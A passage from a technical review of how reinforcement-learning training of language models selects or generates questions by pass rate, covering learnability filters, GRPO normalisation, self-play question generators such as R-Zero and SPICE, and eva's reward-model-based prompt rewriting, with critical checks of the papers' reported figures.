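| 0.01 | 8% | 4% | 6% | 20% |

In very large groups, the division increases the relative effect of the hardest question fivefold. In groups of eight, the division makes little difference, because over 90% of the groups for that question contain no right answer. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.99 give the same figures as 0.1 and 0.01.

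Bay and Yearick also calculated how many answers a group needs for the average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with a large group. The group needs 11 answers at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05. A fixed group size therefore uses more answers than necessary on medium questions and too few on hard ones.

Researchers disagree about whether training should favour p = 1/2. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *DisCO* (2025) objects that *Dr. GRPO* is still biased, because it weights each question by p(1 − p). Foster and colleagues, who want training to favour learnable questions, report that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model got much better results without the division.

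The two versions can also be seen as having different objectives. Training without the division raises the average success rate, while training with it in large groups raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which gives more credit for a given gain in success when the success rate is near 0 or 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO optimises a rescaled success probability. Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every question, but they weight questions differently during training.

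Bay and Yearick compared the versions with and without the division in a simulation with 6,000 questions and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of questions was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of the gap may come from step size, because leaving out the division at least halves every update. Each simulated question also had its own parameter, so the result does not show how well a language model would do on new questions.

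### Noise in measured pass rates

A filter based on p has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. One that keeps tasks with three to seven successes in ten attempts will keep 89% of tasks with p = 0.5, but also 32% of those with p = 0.2 and 7% of those with p = 0.1.

Even if the filter keeps only 7% of tasks with p = 0.1, they can make up much of the selection when hard tasks are common. From a pool of 100 tasks with p = 0.5 and 1,000 with p = 0.1, it would keep about 89 of the p = 0.5 tasks and 70 of the p = 0.1 tasks. About 44% of the selected tasks would then be much harder than they appeared. With 40 attempts per task and the same limits of 30% and 70%, the filter would keep only 9% of tasks with p = 0.2, but measuring the pass rates would take four times as much compute.

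Ranking tasks by estimated learnability has the same problem. With eight attempts per task, a task gets the top score only if exactly four attempts succeed. This happens 27% of the time when p = 0.5 and 5% of the time when p = 0.2, so a large supply of hard tasks can fill many of the top places.

A question that the model usually fails can still, by luck, get an even split of right and wrong among the eight answers used for selection. If GRPO trains on those same answers, the split still produces a large update. If the program instead stores the question for later, as Sampling For Learnability does with levels, most later attempts will fail.

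### Filtering a fixed set of questions

Most direct tests of learnability on language models choose from existing questions, so the score can be studied without training a generator. The mildest filter removes only questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) calls this dynamic sampling and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full. With this filter, DAPO reached the same performance in fewer training steps.

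*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports that refilling the batch meant generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it.

Dynamic sampling also changes what the model learns from hard questions. The filter keeps nearly every right answer to a hard question, since it almost always belongs to a mixed group, but discards many wrong answers because they belong to groups with no right answers, where every advantage is zero. Removing these zeros raises the average penalty per wrong answer. For groups of eight, it rises about twofold at p = 0.1 and fifteenfold at p = 0.01. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that this teaches the model to avoid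 particular wrong answers more than to repeat rare right ones. However, the advantages within each group still sum to zero, so the imbalance is only in the average per answer.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a related problem. At p = 0.1, mixed groups of eight average 18% right answers because groups with no right answers are left out. Comparing right answers with this inflated average makes their advantage too small, and dividing by the standard deviation does not correct the error.

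*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) generates more answers to hard questions instead of discarding them. This could recover some questions like task B from the first section, which the learner solves once in fifty attempts.

### Stricter filters

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested how strict a filter should be. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem until they had 16 problems within the chosen range. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests.

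| Measured pass rate of the problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.3% |
| Above 0 | 24.9% |
| Below 1 | 24.2% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 27.3% |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |

Stricter filters did better up to a point. With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. Filtering by pass rates measured before training helped the smaller model less, and its best average was 28.4%. Such pass rates go out of date as the model improves.

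The second and third rows suggest that small score differences are weak evidence, because removing problems that give GRPO almost nothing to learn from should not lower the score by one or two points. One of the five tests, based on the AIME competition, seems to have had only 30 questions, so the largest gain reported on it, 10 percentage points, amounts to three questions.

Training with the strictest filter beat the best validation result of unfiltered training in less than half as many steps. However, it needed many more answers to fill each batch and took longer overall than training with the milder filters, partly because the measured pass rates are noisy. With 16 answers per problem, a measured pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 means seven, eight or nine right answers, so the filter rejects 45% of problems that the model solves exactly half the time.

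Bae and colleagues' theoretical argument for this kind of filter is weaker than their experiments. They measure how far the initial model is from an ideal one, where a setting β controls how strongly training discourages change. Their exact formula for this distance is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

They state that the distance is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is largest at p = 1/2. But the bound fails at p = 1/2 and β = 1, where the exact distance is 0.120 and the bound is 0.125. The two agree closely only when β is large. At β = 0.1, the exact distance is largest at p = 0.1, so it favours hard questions, as regret does.

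### Training on the most learnable questions

Foster and colleagues tested learnability with a method called LILO. Before each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each question in a pool four times the size of the training batch. LILO then trains the model only on the quarter of the pool with the highest estimated p(1 − p). The experiments used three reinforcement learning methods and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how much sooner LILO reached the best accuracy of ordinary training, and the accuracy on test questions.

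| Method and training questions | Reduction in training steps | Test accuracy without and with LILO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 2.5-fold | 19.1%, 21.8% |
| PPO, GSM8K | 1.9-fold | 51.1%, 53.2% |
| VinePPO, MATH | 3.2-fold | 22.8%, 24.9% |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 3.3-fold | 53.2%, 55.9% |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 1.5-fold | 35.5%, 37.1% |

MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains easier school problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixture. The gains are consistent but modest, and step counts don't include the time spent on extra attempts. With PPO, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so 2.5 times fewer steps meant roughly half the training time. VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per question, so LILO added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

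Foster and colleagues found that storing learnable questions and replacing them only occasionally, as in Sampling For Learnability, led to severe overfitting, where a model does well on its training questions but not on new ones. They therefore selected new questions at every step, but a gap between training and test results remained. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. By then learnable questions had become hard to find, and they had to double the pool for VinePPO.

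Training on questions with high learnability did not always improve performance much. When LILO was applied to a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning on the same questions, it still found many with high learnability, but performance barely improved. The model might have reached its capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. The LILO paper also points out that a question about the result of a coin toss would have a high score although the model could only guess, as in the T-mazes.

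### Predicting pass rates in 2026

More recent methods are designed to avoid generating answers that will be discarded. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) trains a network, as part of ordinary training, to estimate each question's current pass rate, then picks the questions with estimates closest to 0.5. This requires no extra answers, but the quality of the selection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

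An alternative is to use results from earlier attempts at each question. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a separate record for each question goes out of date as the model learns and provides no information about similar questions. The paper instead trains a small model to predict pass rates across questions.

*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses past results only to make a shortlist. It then checks the shortlist by measuring how uncertain the current model is when it reads each question, which takes much less compute than generating full answers. Questions whose answers were all right or all wrong keep a small chance of being revisited, in case the model has changed.

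These methods reduce the computation needed to select questions, but it is less clear that any fixed rule picks the best ones. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports 58 GRPO training runs with models of two sizes. It tested another score, based on how strongly a question activates the parts of the model involved in reasoning. It found evidence against the idea that higher-scoring questions make better training data. Which questions helped most depended on the variety of the question pool, the model's capacity and the difficulty of the final test.

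## Paying question generators for the solver's pass rate

Filters choose among existing questions, but a language model can also write new ones. Since 2025, several systems have trained a model to do this by rewarding it based on how often the solver answers its questions correctly. The training loop is the same as for mazes, but generating text instead of levels creates two difficulties.

A maze generator only fills in a simulator's settings, so everything it produces is a maze. A question generator can write any text, including questions that contradict themselves, leave out a necessary fact or repeat an earlier question with new numbers. A newly written mathematics problem also comes without a correct answer to check against, whereas a simulator detects when the agent reaches the goal. Without a correct answer, the pass rate p can't be measured, and learnability and related objectives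 all depend on p.

Besides a reward, such a system therefore needs a source of answers and a way to keep its questions varied. The generator and solver may be two models, or one model given different instructions for each role.

### Where the correct answers come from

Running code is the most reliable source of correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs each program to find the output. Each question hides the program, the input or the output. In deduction questions, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction questions, it sees the program and the output and can give any input that produces that output. In induction questions, it sees a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half.

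A program qualifies only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of packages that could harm the computer, and gives the same output when run twice. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input. To keep the questions varied, the generator's prompt includes a few of its earlier questions and an instruction to write something different.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt that names only a topic, such as algebra word problems. They choose the source of answers according to how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. For programming problems, checking is much easier, so the generator also writes five unit tests, each of which compares a program's output with an expected result. For arithmetic and algebra, checking takes about as much work as solving, so they use a majority vote, in which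 the solver answers the question several times and the system treats the most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote for every question. *D²Evo* also uses a vote, but a stronger outside model, GPT-5.2, checks the labels before the solver trains on them. With a vote, p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If the solver gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten, p is 0.6 even though its true pass rate may be zero.

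Generators can also work from documents. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the generator is given a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. One model plays both generator and solver, but only the generator is given the passage, so it has information that the solver lacks. At step 50 of training, given a passage about the solar system's scale, the generator wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. By step 480, it used the same passage to write a question about how far away a star must be for an alien moon of a given size and distance to cover it exactly.

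In *Search Self-play*, the generator receives a known answer, such as a person's name, looks up facts about it with a search tool, and writes a question with that answer. The method then rejects questions that the solver cannot answer even when given the documents the generator found.

### Six reward formulas

The table gives the generator's reward at five pass rates. The last row is learnability multiplied by four, so that its maximum is also 1.

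| System | Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if every attempt fails | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | Code execution |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1 if results are mixed, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Majority vote, or the generator's unit tests |
| R-Zero | 1 minus twice the distance of p from 1/2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | Majority vote |
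| SPICE | exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)²/0.02) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 | Source document |
| D²Evo | 1 for p from 0.4 to 0.6, falling steeply outside | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | Majority vote, checked by GPT-5.2 |
| Search Self-play | 1 − p | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | Answer chosen in advance |
| Learnability × 4 | 4p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | |

Two of these systems reward the generator most for questions that the solver usually fails, as regret does, while three reward it most for questions the solver answers correctly half the time. Self-Questioning Language Models gives the same reward for any pass rate strictly between 0% and 100%.

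The three rewards that peak at one half differ in how quickly they fall as p moves away from it. SPICE's reward is a bell curve in the variance p(1 − p), not in p. Since p(1 − p) − 0.25 equals −(p − 0.5)², the reward is exp(−50(p − 0.5)⁴), which has a much flatter top than an ordinary bell curve. At p = 0.3, SPICE's reward is 0.92, while R-Zero's is 0.60 and D²Evo's is 0.56. D²Evo's reward is (p/0.4)² below its band and ((1 − p)/0.4)² above it.

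Some cells need a qualification. With a majority vote, at least one answer always agrees with the most common one, so p cannot be zero. If all ten of the solver's answers differ, p is 0.1 and R-Zero gives a reward of 0.2. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating a question as too hard when every answer is different. Their programming version replaces the pass rate with a reward for problems where the solver's program passes some but not all of the five tests. A problem on which the solver's program passes every test half the time and none otherwise would get no reward, although its learnability is as high as possible.

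The reward shapes also differ less in practice than in the table, because a generator's reward depends on only a few attempts. Absolute Zero's rule is the same as the one in *More*, so its average reward with n attempts is 1 − p − (1 − p)^n. For n = 8, the average at p = 0.1 is 0.47, rather than the 0.90 given by 1 − p, and the maximum is at about p = 0.26. With more attempts, the maximum moves towards harder questions, to p = 0.17 for n = 16 and p = 0.06 for n = 64.

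If the correct answer is known, the average all-or-nothing reward equals the share of GRPO groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The reward therefore encourages the generator to write questions that give the solver any training signal.

### R-Zero from start to finish

Huang and colleagues begin with two copies of the same model, one as generator and one as solver. Each round has three stages:

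1. The solver stays fixed while the generator trains for five steps with GRPO. For every question the generator writes, the solver gives ten answers, and their agreement with the majority determines the reward.
2. The generator writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the program keeps a question if three to seven of the answers match the pseudo-label.
3. The generator stays fixed while the solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps, again with GRPO. The solver gives five answers to each question and earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

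The next round starts with the improved solver, so the generator gets a lower reward for questions that used to split the solver's answers evenly. The main results were measured after three rounds, or 45 solver steps.

The generator is prompted to write a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. It must also give the final answer, but the training label comes from the vote.

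Difficulty alone would make a poor reward, because a generator that found one suitable question could write it over and over. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty. The program compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and groups the questions that are most alike. The penalty for a question is the size of its group divided by the size of the batch. The final reward is

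max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − group size/batch size)

In a batch of 128, the penalty for repetition is less than 0.01 for a question unlike any other and 0.5 for a question in a group of 64 similar ones. Because BLEU compares wording, the penalty would probably fail to catch two questions that pose the same problem with different stories. A question outside the required format gets zero reward.

The filter in the second stage is a data gate, which decides which generated questions enter the training set and is separate from the reward. It removes questions that are too easy or too hard. It is also a rough quality check, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable.

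Five training steps do not make the generator precise about difficulty, so the gate still has many questions to reject. *D²Evo* found that R-Zero's questions were spread fairly evenly across the difficulty levels, while its own were mostly of medium difficulty.

### R-Zero's gains and ablations

The main test model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues report two mathematics averages for it after three rounds, 49.93 in their main results and 49.07 in their figures and ablations. The table below uses 49.07 because they compare that score with the versions that lack a component. The mathematics column averages seven tests, and the general column averages three tests of broader reasoning.

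| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 26.34 |
| Full R-Zero | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| Without the filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |

The full method gained 6.5 points in mathematics. Half of that gain disappeared without the repetition penalty, so variety mattered at least as much as filtering by difficulty. In general reasoning, the method gained 4.8 points by these figures, although the paper's abstract gives 7.54. The difficulty filter mattered more than the penalty there, since almost all of the gain disappeared without the filter.

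Larger and different models also improved in the main results. Qwen3-8B-Base's mathematics score rose from 48.64 to 53.72, and two Llama-based models gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. Dropping the instruction to write only mathematics problems changed both Qwen models' averages by about half a point or less.

Training with R-Zero worked almost as well as training on human-labelled problems. Across the seven mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.55 after training on labelled data, 49.93 after R-Zero and 51.03 after training on a mixture of the two. Using R-Zero first and labelled data afterwards worked better than mixing them.

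Huang and colleagues also tried using one shared model as both question generator and solver. Its average score after each of the first three rounds was 47.31, 46.95 and 45.57, while the two-model version scored 48.06, 48.44 and 49.12. Both versions did worse in a fourth round, by which time most of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The shared model's labels were less accurate from the start, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

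*D²Evo* found the opposite. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, sharing one model between the roles gave a mathematics average of 51.35, compared with 49.99 for two models. Unlike R-Zero, D²Evo gives the generator a real problem with its solution and subject, and asks for a new problem of comparable difficulty. In each round, it chooses real problems of medium difficulty for the current solver, which trains on both these and the generated problems. The real problems and the outside checks may keep a shared model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but neither paper tested this.

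D²Evo used about 1,400 real problems for this result. Training on 19,000 labelled problems gave 49.28, and training D²Evo's solver without the generated questions gave 48.71. Choosing the real problems at random, regardless of difficulty, gave 49.22. GPT-5.2 supplied the worked solutions for the real problems and checked the generated labels, so the system had more outside help than the small number of problems suggests.

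### Generators that must know the answer

*SAGE* rewards its question generator without estimating a pass rate from many attempts. The generator, called the Setter, writes a problem and predicts the solution, and the solver then attempts the problem independently. The Setter earns a positive reward only if its own answer is right and the solver's is wrong. In one version, the problems are Python programs, and running them shows which answers are right. In the other, an outside language model judges answers to mathematics problems.

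This closely resembles the regret estimate in PAIRED, which rewards levels where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. Suppose the Setter is right with probability a, the solver is right with probability p, and the two results are independent. The Setter gets a positive reward with probability a(1 − p). PAIRED's estimate also averages a(1 − p) if each agent makes one attempt, success scores 1, and negative estimates count as zero. Both values equal learnability, p(1 − p), when the two players are equally good (a = p).

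PAIRED's antagonist enters the finished maze with the same limited view as the protagonist, so its success shows that an agent in the learner's position can reach the goal. A Setter's success doesn't show this, because the Setter can start from the answer. It could, for example, multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which it already knows but the solver may have no practical way to find. The Setter would be right every time, but the solver would always fail and have little prospect of improving.

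A Setter that starts from the answer when building a problem can also be right far more often than the solver, even if the two are equally able. This is an advantage over PAIRED, which finds hard levels only when its antagonist is better than the protagonist.

SAGE improved models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by up to 10% on MATH. Removing the opponent but still rewarding answers that passed execution cut this improvement by 40% to 70%, so rewarding verified answers accounts for only part of the gain.

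Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a related system, PasoDoble, in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. Its generator also writes the answers, and it draws on text from a pre-training dataset so that its questions are sound and varied. The generator is rewarded only for valid questions at the limit of the solver's ability. The generator and solver start as copies of one model and train together. The method improved the solver's mathematical reasoning.

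Search Self-play fits the same pattern, although its reward is 1 − p. It accepts a question only if the solver answers it correctly when given the generator's search results. For an accepted question, the reward is therefore the solver's score with the documents, which is always 1, minus its average score without them, p. The solver with the documents corresponds to PAIRED's antagonist, but has a built-in advantage.

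At first, ambiguous questions could pass this check. For example, the generator could find five biographies and ask which person was born earliest. The question is easy to answer with those biographies on hand, but a solver that can search for anyone can't tell which people it means. *Search Self-play* reduces the problem by mixing four unrelated documents into the check. The generator doesn't know which documents will be added, so it must write questions that still have a clear answer when they are present.

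### How much training the generator adds

A model can write questions without ever being rewarded for them, so several papers compare the full system with one that trains only the solver. The scores below are averages over each paper's own tests, and R-Zero's are from its main results.

| System and model | Before training | Only the solver trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
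| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 |

When the generator received no training of its own, Absolute Zero kept 80% of its improvement, R-Zero kept a third on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger one, and Search Self-play kept a third.

This may be partly because Absolute Zero uses a single model, so training the solver also changed the model that wrote the questions, even without a reward for writing them. In Search Self-play, the untrained generator stayed the same, and the solver soon answered about 90% of the generator's questions correctly. The solver's scores on two separate tests then began to fall.

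Zhao and colleagues found that other parts of their system mattered more than the generator's reward. The average fell from 46.8 to 43.8 when the generator no longer saw its earlier questions, and to 43.3 when it wrote only deduction questions. Their best model with 7 billion parameters was a version specialised in code, whose average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. It scored 1.8 points above the best earlier model in their comparison, which was trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

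Rewarded generators write harder questions as the solver improves. Liu and colleagues gave questions from successive versions of SPICE's generator to one fixed solver, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they kept the generator fixed and tested successive solvers, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 44.9 when trained with SPICE and 43.0 when trained on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model, which had more knowledge but did not adapt to the solver.

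Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, saw the same trend in Absolute Zero. They sampled 800 deduction questions from different points in training, and the later ones were harder for both the trained and the original model. The trained model was more likely than the original to get at least one right answer in k attempts when k was small, but the original did better when k was large, though not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that self-play mostly made correct answers more likely on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

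Some of the gains from self-play come from learning to put answers in the required format. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, self-play raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%. Rewarding the model only for correct formatting raised it to 55.3%, more than two thirds of that gain. The format reward explains much less of the improvement in three-digit multiplication, where self-play raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% and the format reward alone raised it to only 82.6%.

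### Direct comparisons of reward shapes

Comparing whole systems reveals little about the effect of their reward formulas, because the systems also differ in their questions, answers and filters. Liu and colleagues isolated that effect by training Qwen3-4B-Base with SPICE under four different rewards. The last column of the table recalculates the overall average from the other two scores, which cover seven mathematics tests and four general ones.

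| Reward in SPICE | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall, as reported | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| 1 for any mixed result | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| R-Zero's | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| SPICE's own | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Both rewards that peak at p = 1/2 did better than the two that do not. The reported lead of SPICE's formula over R-Zero's is 1.3 points, but the recalculated lead is 0.8. The comparison does not include a measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so a difference that small could be chance.

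The larger gap, between Absolute Zero's reward and SPICE's, also needs some caution. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero's reward as one minus the success rate. If their version left out the exception for questions that every attempt fails, they were testing a minimax reward. The general and overall scores in that row are also identical to the ones the paper's main results give for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trained on code instead of documents. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

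Chae and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, putting R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero and changing nothing else. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's success must come mainly from its other components.

The two experiments gave different results about which reward shape is better, possibly because their answers come from different sources, though neither experiment tested this. In Absolute Zero, Python has confirmed every answer, so a question the solver rarely gets right is still sound. In SPICE, the generator takes the answer from a document and may take the wrong one, or may write a question that makes no sense without the passage. A low pass rate may therefore mean the question is flawed, and a reward that favours low pass rates would encourage the generator to write bad questions.

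Results differ more between papers than between formulas. On the same seven mathematics tests, R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base averages 49.9 in its own paper, 46.9 in the rerun by *D²Evo*, and 45.0 in the scores that Liu and colleagues obtained with the published code. Differences in testing account for some of the spread, since the untrained model's average also varies from 40.3 to 43.9, but the improvement over the untrained model still ranges from 3.0 to 7.4 points.

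R-Zero and D²Evo do not show which reward shape works best, because neither paper tested another shape. Both justify their choice with a bound from Bae and colleagues, but that bound can exceed the quantity it is supposed to limit. Even a correct bound that peaked at p = 1/2 would not be a reason to prefer R-Zero's triangle to SPICE's flatter curve.

The exact shape of the reward between the two ends therefore seems to be a minor choice. The treatment of questions with p = 0 matters much more when the reward rises as the solver fails. Search Self-play gives a reward of 1 for a question the solver never answers correctly, and only its check with the documents separates hard questions from unanswerable ones. With the check and four unrelated documents, training raised the average on three general question-answering tests from 48.2 to 60.0, and the average on four tests that require combining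 several facts from 36.5 to 41.6. Without the check, the same reward raised these averages to only 49.5 and 36.7.

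## Prompt generators scored by a reward model

The systems described so far mark each answer right or wrong, even if the mark comes only from a vote. Many requests, such as writing an essay or planning a project, have no single right answer, so the solver has no pass rate on them. Preference training relies instead on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores predict which of two answers to the same prompt people will prefer:

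chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change these predictions, so a score of 5 may be good on one prompt and poor on another. The scores also have no fixed maximum, so the best achievable score is unknown, and therefore so is the regret.

A generator can estimate regret by comparing several answers to the same prompt and taking the gap between the best score and the average or worst one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that these gaps also matter for training, because the signal shrinks toward zero when a prompt's answers score nearly alike. Noise may then dominate the signal that is left.

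### eva's estimate of regret

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) built a system called eva around this estimate in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*. Designers don't know which prompts users will write, so eva uses a minimax regret objective, as PAIRED does.

Since the optimal solver is unknown, eva uses the best of the current solver's own answers in its place. The score of a prompt x, which Ye and colleagues call its informativeness, is

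info(x) = best score − baseline score

The online version, which updates the solver after each small batch of prompts, uses the average score as the baseline. The offline version, which prepares a whole set of prompts before training on it, uses the worst score. Ye and colleagues chose these baselines because they worked well in experiments.

PAIRED also estimates regret as best minus average, but here one model supplies both numbers. The gap therefore reflects only what the solver already achieves some of the time. A solver that always gives the same poor answer has high regret but a gap of zero. If scores could only be 1 or 0, the average best-minus-worst gap over six answers would equal the chance that the six include both scores. That chance is 0.97 if each answer scores 1 with probability p = 0.5, and 0.11 if p = 0.02. Although the score is derived from regret, it favours prompts of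 medium difficulty, as learnability does.

### Rewriting prompts

One offline round has five steps:

1. The solver writes six answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program samples a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with large gaps.
3. A language model rewrites each sampled prompt several times, for example by adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps or changing the topic.
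4. The program builds a new training set with 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
5. The solver answers the new prompts and trains on the best and worst answer to each. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

eva does not train its prompt generator. Like ACCEL, it alters tasks that scored well. ACCEL tests each altered level before storing it, but offline eva samples from the rewritten prompts at random, so a prompt that is impossible to satisfy can go straight into training.

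### Results on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and picks the better one. The solver, Gemma-2-9B, won 41.3% of these comparisons before training. The table gives its win rate after one round of training on human prompts, and after a second round on either eva's prompts or 10,000 new human ones. SPPO, SimPO and ORPO are alternatives to DPO.

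| Training method | First round | Second round, eva | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

The 8.5-point gain with DPO comes mostly from the second round, since a second round with new human prompts gained 8.2. A win rate measured on 500 prompts is uncertain by about two points either way, so only the SimPO result clearly favors eva over human prompts. But eva did at least as well in all four cases without another 10,000 human prompts.

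The online results are stronger evidence. With RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, training on 10,000 human prompts gave a win rate of 52.6%. Training on 10,000 prompts that included some rewritten by eva gave 57.3%. With 30,000 prompts, all derived from the original 10,000, eva reached 62.4%, while ordinary training needed 60,000 human prompts to reach 62.7%.

More offline rounds of eva raised the win rate only slightly. With DPO, it reached 62.0% after the second round and 62.2% after the third. Ye and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the reward model stays fixed while the prompts move away from the kind it was trained on.

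### Alternative scores

Ye and colleagues also repeated the DPO experiment with other ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Large gap, best minus worst | 60.1% |
| Large gap, best minus average | 60.0% |
| Large gap, best minus second best | 60.0% |
| High average score | 58.5% |
| None (random choice) | 57.5% |
| Low average score | 56.7% |
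| High variance of scores | 54.8% |
| Small gap, best minus worst | 52.3% |

Favouring large gaps scored almost 8 points higher than favouring small ones, which is good evidence that the gap carries useful information. However, it beat random choice by only 2.6 points. Rewriting the prompts contributed more than selecting them by gap, since training on large-gap prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3%.

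The poor result for variance is puzzling. Ye and colleagues say that variance is only weakly correlated with the gap between the best and worst scores. But for any six scores, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is between 29% and 50% of that gap, so variance and the gap should rank prompts in a similar order. Weighting by variance concentrates the sampling on fewer prompts, but this seems unlikely to explain the result, since always taking the prompts with the largest gaps concentrates it even more and gave 59.5%. Chance may partly explain the result, as the paper mentions only one random seed.

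Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, later tested a different kind of variance against the gap. They turned each pair of scores into a preference probability with the formula above and took the variance of those probabilities. A single extreme score has less influence on this measure, because leads of 5 and 10 points both give a probability close to 1. They selected half of the prompts in each of two existing datasets, using reward models of three sizes. Selecting by preference variance beat selecting by the gap in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points of win rate. They also say that the advantage is larger with the smallest reward model, but their figures don't show this. The advantage was 1.0 and 1.5 points with the smallest model, compared with 2.0 and 1.4 with the largest.

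### When the reward model is erratic

All of these scores depend on gaps reflecting differences in quality. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, but they scored the same answers differently. Such errors alone can create gaps. If six answers are equally good and their scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 2.5 on average.

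The scores in this example are invented. One prompt asks how vaccines work, and its six answers range from wrong to clear and correct. The other asks for a birthday greeting, and its six answers are equally good, but reward model 1 scores them erratically.

| Answer | Vaccines, model 1 | Vaccines, model 2 | Greeting, model 1 | Greeting, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
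| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
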